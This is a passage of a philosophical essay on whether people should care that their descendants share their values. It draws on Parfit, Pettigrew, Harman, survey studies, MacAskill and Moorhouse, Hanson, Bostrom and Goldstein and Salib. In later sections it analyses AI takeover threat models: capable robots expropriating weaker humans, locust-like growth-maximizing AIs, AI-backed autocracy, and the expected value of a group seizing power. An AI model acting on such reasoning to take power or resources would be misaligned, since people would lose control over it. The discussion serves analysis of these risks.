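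On Parfit's argument, the weight of future values never depended on one person persisting. The case of one life is therefore more useful for thinking about generations, even though no one person persists from now until 2400. The argument assumes that some values are better justified than others. An anti-realist can do without that assumption and refuse to help a future self who admires cruelty simply because she herself is against it now. The sceptic's question of whether she is right also has less force against her, because she claims only to care.

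Her position makes some reasons hard to explain. A student who finds pensions boring seems to have a reason to start one, because he will want the money at seventy. Parfit thinks that subjectivists, who derive reasons from desires, can't explain why such future reasons have authority now. Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit is partly right, since future reasons do sometimes count in present deliberation. An anti-realist can explain the student's reason if he now cares how his old age goes. She can also explain why someone has a reason to act for people in 2400, but only if that person already cares about them.

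People sometimes stop valuing something without changing their minds about its worth. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. He thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. Our descendants might lose interest in opera in the same way. That would disappoint an opera lover of today, and she has a reason now to endow a theatre, but her wish gives people in 2400 no reason to attend.

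### Averaging over past, present and future selves

According to Bricker, in *Prudence*, we should judge whether someone lived prudently by that person's own concept of the good. He immediately raises the difficulty that this concept changes throughout life. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to solve it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) by combining the different concepts. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, as he explains in his post for Open for Debate. His present values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and to decide as follows:

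1. Describe the possible states of the world in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves cares about.
2. Assign each state the value that each past, present and future self would give it.
3. Take a weighted average of these values.
4. Use his present beliefs about how likely each state is to work out which choice has the highest expected value.

Suppose a woman's present self values a life with an adopted child at 30 and a life without one at 60. As a parent, she would value the life with the child at 90. If she stayed childless, she would later value that life at 55. If we ignore past selves and uncertainty, and give her future self weight *w* and her present self weight 1 − *w*, adopting scores 30 + 60*w* and staying childless scores 60 − 5*w*. She should then adopt if *w* is above about 0.46. The decision depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes much of the book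 to how to set them.

Formally, the method extends easily to generations, because it began as a method for groups. A project description from the University of Bristol compares it to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. But the weights are harder to justify between generations. The woman already has some reason to listen to her later self, since she will be the one packing school lunches. No person or committee includes both us and the people of 2400. If we weighted ourselves and the next nine generations equally, we would have a tenth of the say, and the rest would go to people whose values partly depend on what we do. An anti-realist can adopt such weights, but they would then express how much she cares about her descendants' aims, which is what μ measures.

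Agreement in itself also adds nothing to Pettigrew's average. If the devotees and the keepers each rate their own future at 80, and we rate both futures at 80, the average is 80 for each, whatever the weights. The devotees' future can score higher only if our own rating already includes a preference for people who share our values.

### Being glad afterwards

A simpler method is to ask which choice we will be glad of. Harman assesses it in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). The method seems sensible when she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and concludes that she should work because she will be glad she did. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way, because if she has the baby, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Harman thinks she should still wait.

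The young mother may later admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. But she prefers that world because she loves the child, and before conceiving she has nobody to love in this way. So Harman rejects the principle that we should now prefer whatever we can predict we will reasonably prefer later. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs are always meant to be true, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer changes with the people we love and the people we become.

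Harman's most disputed example is about parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Without it, the child will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, shaped by deaf culture, and the parents will be glad that he is who he is. Harman thinks that their gladness would be reasonable, but that they should still choose the implant. That conclusion relies on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people reject. Her objection to reasoning from future gladness doesn't depend on that view, because the parents would be glad whichever choice they made. We also shouldn't choose whatever we would be *more* glad of. Mary, for example, has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would make the whole family worse off, but she would feel far more strongly about that child's existence than about having been prudent.

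In ordinary cases, being glad afterwards that one did something is still evidence that one should have done it. Harman will be glad she worked on the paper because working was better, which is also why she should work. Gladness is not evidence when it comes from misleading information, attachment to someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

Harman's point applies even more strongly to generations. Data-lovers would be as glad of their values as devotees would be of theirs, so we can't use their gladness to decide which of them to hope for. Pettigrew discusses a related problem, raised by Paul and Sunstein, about nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed. An upbringing shapes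 people's values far more thoroughly than any nudge.

An anti-realist has to read Harman's claim that one choice is better as a claim about what she cares about when she chooses. The argument still works on this reading, and it fits her view rather well. We can reasonably prefer a future of devotees, and the data-lovers can reasonably be glad that we didn't get it, without either side being mistaken.

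### What psychologists have measured

Philosophers' examples show which attitudes are coherent, but not which ones people have. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) ran eight studies with 595 participants, about 74 per study. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In one study the world had limited climate change, in others it had relaxed abortion laws or legalized marijuana, and in five studies various religious groups had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems and development (such as crime and education), in people's warmth, competence and morality, and in their values. The researchers then examined which of these expectations went with support for the change.

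Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) reports that benevolence was the strongest common element. People were more willing to support a change if they expected it to make others friendlier and more moral. This suggests that people care about their successors' character as well as their wealth and education. But kind neighbours also make life better, so a person with λ = 0 should want them too. People can also be warm and honest without sharing the rest of a participant's values.

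People don't seem to expect much of this benevolence. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* reports that, across cultures, ordinary people expect their societies to become more competent but less warm. In three studies on imagined ideal societies, *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) found that people given to utopian thinking were more inclined to criticize and try to change their own society, and also to find compensation in the ideal. These studies show how pictures of the future affect people's engagement with the present, but not whether people would give up anything to have their descendants agree with them.

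Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) deal more directly with agreement in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*. They asked 254 Americans for their own views on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and for predictions about other people's views. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% predicted that more Americans would want this in twenty years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder. In another study, with 602 participants, supporters of Donald Trump thought that 49% of the people taking the survey supported him and that 57% would a year later. His opponents thought that 37% supported him and that 29% would a year later.

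The pattern also appeared abroad. In a study of 824 participants from Britain, China, Japan and the Netherlands, 62% expected most of their fellow citizens to share their political leaning in twenty years, compared with about a third by chance, though the result was not significant in the Netherlands. The pattern was stronger when people thought of their opinion as objective. The researchers asked some participants to explain why a sensible person might prefer their own kind of phone, and others to explain why a sensible person might prefer the competing kind. In the first group, 85% expected their own kind to be more popular in five years, compared with 70% in the second.

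Such expectations may affect what people do. The researchers sent emails to 660,542 addresses on a Democratic fundraising list. Half of the emails said that the party's candidate for governor of Florida was leading in a poll, and half said that he was losing. The emails with good news brought in 145 donations, and those with bad news brought in 196. These are very few donations for such a large mailing, and a poll a few months before an election is very different from value drift. But the result fits the idea that people work less for a future they think is coming anyway.

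Rogers and colleagues measured what people expect, not what they want, and someone can expect agreement without caring about it or want it without hoping to get it. Their results still suggest a problem with simply asking people to describe a good future. If people assume that their descendants will agree with them, they will picture devotees without having considered keepers, and we won't be able to tell from their enthusiasm whether they like the hospitals, the agreement or both.

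None of these studies keeps the outcome fixed while varying what future people care about, so none can separate the importance of shared values from that of the outcome. An experiment that did so could ask each participant to name something she cares about for its own sake, such as wild places. She would then read the complete histories of two countries that protected their wild places equally well and had equal health, wealth and art. People in one country loved wild places, while people in the other protected them out of devotion to their ancestors, and both peoples got what they wanted. The researchers would ask which history she would rather have happen, then add years of healthy life to the country she had not chosen until she changed her mind.

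Some participants, chosen at random, would read about histories that were still going on. If they demanded more years than the others, the difference would estimate how much of the preference is about safety. Other participants would read about a good that needs an audience, such as music, to show how much the preference depends on the goods being different. A third group would read about a value they had said they did not hold, such as love of opera, and choose between people who loved opera and people who staged it equally well for their ancestors. If this group also favoured the people who loved opera for its own sake, and demanded as many years to give them up, the preference would be for people whose motives fit what they do. The results would be evidence that participants want descendants to share their values only if participants demanded more years when the values were their own.

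## How much of what we value people with other values would bring about

The keepers run good hospitals because the example is set up that way. Whether real people with other values would do so is mostly a question of fact, and for anyone with a low λ, that question matters more than the choice between two equally healthy countries. We are already one test case, because our values have drifted from those of our ancestors.

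### How a medieval widow might rank us

Imagine a devout widow in Norwich in 1300 who wants her children to survive and have enough to eat. She also wants people to worship God, help the poor and die in a state of grace. Perhaps half the children born in her parish die before they grow up, and a famine that begins in 1315 will kill about a tenth of the English.

Modern Norwich would astonish her, because nearly every child lives. But she would also find shops open on Sundays and banks lending at interest, and she would learn that in the 2021 census fewer than half the people in England and Wales called themselves Christian. Suppose that her own city scores 20 out of 100 for health and food and 70 for religion, while ours scores 95 and 15. These numbers are invented. If religion has a weight of *p* and health and food have the rest, her city is worth

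20(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 20 + 50*p*,

and ours is worth 95(1 − *p*) + 15*p* = 95 − 80*p*. She should prefer our city if *p* is below about 0.58. A mother who has buried three children might well be below that. A woman who thinks that most of us will burn in hell for ever is surely above it.

Her fear of hell rests on a belief about the facts. If there is no hell, nobody has gone there because our churches are empty, and she has lost only the worship, which she may also value for its own sake. To judge how much, by their own standards, our ancestors have lost through drift, we have to separate what they valued from what they mistakenly thought would secure it. The answer also depends on how they would count. More than two billion people now call themselves Christians, several times the world's population in 1300, so the widow might be pleased with the world as a whole even if Norwich disappointed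 her.

The changes she would welcome mostly gave clear benefits to people who had gone without them. Other changes have no obvious direction. We rarely see our second cousins, and we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. If somebody insults us, we go to court or do nothing. A knight might agree that courts are fairer than duels and still find us spineless. Societies also strike different balances between pride and humility, or honesty and tact, and these balances may shift in no particular direction. Many of our ancestors would think we have degenerated, and we would probably think our descendants had degenerated in similar ways. Even the clear benefits involved losses for some people. Slaveholders lost out when slavery ended, and in a hymn published in 1848, God still puts the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate.

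How good the result looks also depends on what we compare it with. At *p* = 0.5, the widow's city is worth 45 and ours is worth 55, so she gained from seven centuries of value drift. But a city with our medicine and her faith would score 95 and 70, making it worth 82.5. Compared with that city, she lost a third of what she might have had. It is hard to know whether such a city was ever possible. The World Values Survey, a poll of people in many countries about what matters to them, shows that societies tend to become more secular as they industrialize. If wealth itself weakens faith, she could not have had both our medicine and her faith.

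The test is only one case, and a fairly easy one. We still love our children, as she did, so we resemble the half-changed heirs more than the capable strangers. We do well by her standards mainly where we still agree with her.

### Agreement that may not last

People today with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement is weak evidence that, in the long run, our descendants will provide these things whatever else they come to care about.

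Their main reason is that people with different values may pursue the same goals at first and different ones later, like the train lines that share a stretch of track and then part. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks that only pleasure is good and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences are good will both pay to cure malaria. Once everyone is healthy, the first may want lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second may regard as nearly worthless. Likewise, later generations shared the widow's wish for bread and for children who survived, but once they had these, they spent their time and money on things she would not have chosen.

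People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours, or to seem to. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If outside pressure produced some of today's agreement, that agreement may not last once the pressure ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so those whose values are close now may diverge as they reflect more. Two people who start from the same spot must still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. This assumes that each keeps to their original direction. If people's values wander at random instead, a journey a hundred times as long will typically take them only ten times as far apart, and their common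 needs may pull them back together. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced technology to let people change their bodies and minds, which would weaken that pull.

Wealth may not make up for disagreement in values. Very rich descendants would soon have enough food and houses, so even a faint concern for others might direct most of their spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this argument somewhat plausible, but point out that today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which brings in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no limit. A person could want to collect galaxies, or to have more monuments to himself than his rival has.

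Their standard is demanding. They ask whether we will reach a "mostly-great" future, which achieves most of the possible value, and they think few kinds of future would qualify. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now says 5% to 10%. By a similar standard, the widow would complain about the 27.5 points she is missing, although our city is better than hers. People who mainly hope that those living in 2400 will be healthy, have music and leave some places wild can be content with much less than the best possible future, and the agreement on health is worth more to them.

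### Goods that people produce for other reasons

Descendants may also produce what we value without agreeing with us about anything. Hardly anyone has worked to make the whole world rich, but it has become far richer because people who wanted money for themselves and their families could usually get it by selling something useful.

But successors who do science only while it is useful to them will produce less of it than people who love knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because it is useful to be well read. Alice ends up with many more, including some she will never open. If machines did all the thinking, being well read might not be useful to Bob.

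Self-interest also does little for anyone who can't bargain. Self-interested people may neglect wild nature or create digital servants designed never to complain. They also have no particular reason to bring happy people into existence, which matters a great deal to a total utilitarian but not to someone who only wants whoever exists to live well.

### Sharing a law with strangers

Some writers would rather rely on our successors' law than on their good will. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson disagreed both with his students, most of whom wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived, and with experts at a workshop, who would accept very capable robots but thought it vital that they have the right values. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country with friends, cheap goods and safety from thieves, rather than compare how citizens answer surveys about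 their values. Once robots are much more capable than people, he thinks, we will be like pensioners choosing where to retire. We will have few skills to sell, but if the locals respect our property, our savings should buy us a comfortable life among them.

*Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that similar tastes can even be a disadvantage. If we all love sea views, our richer neighbours will outbid us for them, and we would be better off if they preferred mountains.

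Hanson's argument assumes that the strong will obey the law when they deal with the weak. His condition is that robots use the same law to keep the peace with us as they use among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he notes that everyone else could agree to kill or enslave some small group today, such as the retired. We don't, presumably in part because the laws that protect pensioners' savings also protect ours. So he wants uploads (human minds copied into software) to live, work and borrow through the same institutions as everybody else.

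At first sight, according to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the strong would take our property whenever it was worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than anything we might produce with it. Suppose the property is worth 10 to the robots, stealing it costs 3, and what we would produce with it is worth 2 to them. They gain 7 by robbing us and 2 by leaving us alone. Now suppose that the robots also hold property worth 1,000 under the same law, and that robbing us adds a 1% risk that they will lose it to each other. That is an expected loss of 10, so robbing us gives them a net loss of 3. But if they can write one law for themselves and another for us, robbing us no longer adds this risk, and they will do it.

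Something like this happened to people of the widow's faith. Rich people in medieval England left land and money to pay priests to say Masses for their souls for ever. In 1547, under a Protestant king, Parliament condemned these endowments as superstitious and gave most of their property to the Crown. The new rulers still believed in property and let ordinary landowners keep their land, but they made an exception for property whose purpose they no longer respected. Some other foundations survived. A few Oxford colleges from the thirteenth century still own land and teach students, though few of those students pray for the founder's soul.

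In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that older generations could sign contracts paying younger ones to keep specific loyalties. He thinks this is far easier and safer than trying to prove that no later generation of machines will ever have values we dislike, and says that history offers many successful precedents. The endowments for Masses were a similar arrangement, but they failed. They suggest that a contract is most at risk when the people who enforce it have come to find the values it protects offensive, which is also when we would most need it.

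Even if the strong keep the law, we get only what we can pay for. According to a reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an AI that wanted *us* to have pleasure would in principle be far better for us than one we had to trade with. Hanson's argument is also mainly about people who live alongside the robots. Someone today who cares whether there are wild valleys in 2400 will be dead by then, so she can't pay for them herself. She needs a trust that the courts will protect, or people alive then who care about the valleys and have money.

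### A trade between two groups

People who want different things can often both gain by trading, so a small group with unusual aims may get a lot of what it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because most owners would rather have his money.

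Suppose that in the future one group holds 90 units of resources and wants only as much computing as possible. Another holds 10 units and wants only enjoyment, which we value too. If each unit of resources yields one unit of whatever its owners want, the groups working separately would produce 90 units of computing and 10 of enjoyment. But suppose they could pool their resources to build computers that are conscious and enjoy their work, and that using all 100 units this way would yield 95 units of computing and 70 of enjoyment. The first group would gain 5 units of computing, and the second would gain 60 units of enjoyment.

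They could also put some of the resources into the mixed use and the rest into pure computing or pure enjoyment. The deal they reach then depends on how well they bargain.

| Arrangement | Computing | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps to itself | 90 | 10 |
| All resources go into the mixed use | 95 | 70 |
| The enjoyment group takes all the gains | 90 | about 72 |
| The computing group takes all the gains | about 99 | 10 |

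Trade could therefore raise enjoyment from 10 to about 72 or leave it at 10. In the worst case, the computing group builds just enough happy computers to provide 10 units of enjoyment and uses everything else for pure computing. Someone who hopes trade will bring about more of what she values should care how well the people who share her values can bargain, as well as how many of them there are.

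There must also be some people who want enjoyment. If nobody did, the computing group would hold all 100 units and would choose 100 of pure computing over 95 from the mixture. The happy computers exist only because a minority is willing to put resources toward them.

The deal also needs goods that people can combine. If each unit in mixed use yields *a* of computing and *b* of enjoyment, the two groups can both gain exactly when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. Here the sum is 0.95 + 0.7 = 1.65. With 0.5 and 0.4, they would do better to use their resources separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the sum will often be low when both groups want as much as possible of something very specific, because whatever is best for one purpose is seldom good for another. Similar values may make a deal harder. Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, and nobody can worship both at once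 in a way that satisfies them both. Either could more easily trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Somebody also has to enforce the deal. Once the groups have pooled their resources, the computing group could rebuild the happy computers as ordinary ones and get 100 instead of 95. If the enjoyment group expects this, it will refuse to pool anything, much as the driver in Parfit's desert leaves behind a man who won't keep his promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent machines to make unbreakable contracts, which would help. But if a majority can ban what it dislikes, a minority may never get the chance to make a contract.

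Threats worry them more. Suppose the computing group could spend 1 unit on creating suffering that the enjoyment group regards as a loss of 50. It demands the enjoyment group's 10 units in return for not doing so. If the enjoyment group believes the threat, it should hand them over, because having nothing is better than 10 − 50 = −40. It then loses everything even though no one has suffered. If people sometimes carry out such threats, a small share of all resources could cancel most of the good in the world, at least for anyone who thinks that suffering outweighs happiness. People who care about suffering are also easier to threaten, and may be less willing to make such threats themselves.

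The two groups are an extreme case, because neither ever has enough. Many present values are easier to satisfy. If a person wants one valley to stay wild, a civilization with many planets could give it to her and still have nearly all its resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a very small share of all resources would nearly satisfy some moral views, and that we should try to make sure they get it. This prospect is more hopeful than their overall estimate for the future, but it too depends on somebody being present to ask for the valley.

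In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib also think the worry about groups that never have enough is overstated. One civilization might specialize in rocket engines and another in turning matter into computers, and both would end up with more than if each had done everything alone. Each year of delay also puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, so faster rockets leave more to divide. Such gains don't require goods that people can combine, but they don't change the shares much either. If specialization made everything 20% more productive, the enjoyment group would go from 10 to 12, far short of 70.

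### Competition

In the cases so far, people have chosen what to make, even if for reasons we don't share. Competition may give the future to whoever grows fastest, even if nobody wanted the result. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* mentions the agricultural revolution as a possible past example.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways this could go badly. Both involve minds that run as software, so a successful worker can easily copy itself. In the first, these minds find it efficient to hand over more and more of their mental work to specialized modules, as a firm hires outside accountants. Eventually the economy is larger and more sophisticated than ever, but nothing conscious remains to enjoy it.

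In the second story, the workers stay conscious but give up everything that isn't economically productive. People joke, dance and make music partly because these were good ways to show possible mates and allies their health and intelligence. If employers or partners could learn a mind's abilities by inspecting its code, it wouldn't need to show off. Minds that still spent time on play would lose work to minds that didn't, and would make fewer copies of themselves. Bostrom offered these stories as possibilities, not predictions. Hanson goes further in *On Evolved Values* and expects that with enough selection our descendants will simply value having more descendants.

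A small difference in growth can leave a group with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One plays a good deal and grows by 2% a year, and the other only works and grows by 3%. After 400 years the group that plays owns about 2% of the total, but it is also about 2,700 times richer than when it started, so there may be far more play in the world than before. This outcome would please people who value the *amount* of play but appall those who care what most minds are like. It also depends on the playful group keeping its wealth. If the workers can take that wealth, or bid up the price of energy until nobody can afford to play, play may disappear.

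Carlsmith raised the problem again in a 2025 talk. He argued that even if we learn to make machines that do what we intend, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that maximize growth and power for their own sake. One commenter thought that letting the locusts compete without restraint would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. He was more worried about cases where attackers in space have an advantage over defenders, which he thought would require serious precautions. So the estimate depends on whether the playful group can defend what it owns.

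Competition can also favour things we like. Animals and people often do better by cooperating, and groups whose members are loyal or kind may outlast groups whose members aren't. But a commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a talk about human values among many competing AIs, argued that a sufficiently capable machine would not need to care about its partners. It could act like a friend whenever it calculated that cooperating would benefit it, and it could similarly explore without curiosity. The commenter cares about real friendship, so for him competition among such machines would not preserve what matters. Someone who values only what cooperation produces, such as peace and cheap food, may not mind.

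Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top that could restrain the competition. That would also remove the rivals who might keep it in check. A reader of Hanson's argument for law had objected that good law must above all prevent anyone from centralizing power.

### Markets and elections

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets governed by democracy are the best way to manage even the very distant future, including one with advanced AI and settlements in space. They think we need neither a single authority nor agreement about values. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real pressure on wages and concentration of wealth, and predicted a crisis. He didn't foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states, or that new kinds of work would appear.

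Their case relies on institutions that make people produce good results for selfish reasons. One of their examples is a theory of how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 million to spend on pleasing her supporters. She can give them cash or build a road worth $5 to every citizen. If she needs only 1,000 supporters, cash gives them $1,000 each, so she pays cash. If she needs 500,000 voters, cash gives them only $2 each, so she builds the road, even if she doesn't care about roads or voters. Elections also let people remove a bad government without knowing what a good one would do, as long as they can tell that things are going badly.

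The two writers conclude that a future with mediocre values might still be good, because markets promote people's welfare even when the people trading are selfish. They disagree with Carlsmith's view that good values need at least some power behind them.

Their argument relies on economic theorems that define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. They admit that a theory that lists specific goods, such as pleasure, art and friendship, gives more reason to worry about what people value. Most present values include such a list. In the earlier formula, markets and elections mainly raise D, the extent to which descendants achieve their own aims, as when an efficient market supplies the data-lovers with excellent archives. These institutions raise O only where those aims overlap with ours, or where we care that people get what they want.

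Animals are a harder case for liberal institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing, which chickens can't do, and that people kill about 200 million chickens a day. Liberal democracies have played a large part in building the farms that raise them. Chickens have no money or votes, so markets and elections will protect them only if enough people with money and votes care about them. The same would be true of digital servants designed never to complain.

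Goldstein and Salib also accept that liberal institutions would need new rules. If every AI could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. According to Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a summary of a podcast interview about the paper, they think advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. An autocrat with loyal AI officials and soldiers would need almost no human supporters, and in the example of the road, he could keep the whole $1 million.

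Goldstein and Salib answer people who would rather seize power for the sake of good values by comparing expected value. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people has a 20% chance of taking over and would then reach 50% of the best possible value, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. If a failed takeover is worth nothing, the attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 50% = 10%, and the group would need a 90% chance of success to match liberalism. But Goldstein and Salib allow that liberalism may achieve only 10% of the best possible value, in which case the two options would have equal expected value.
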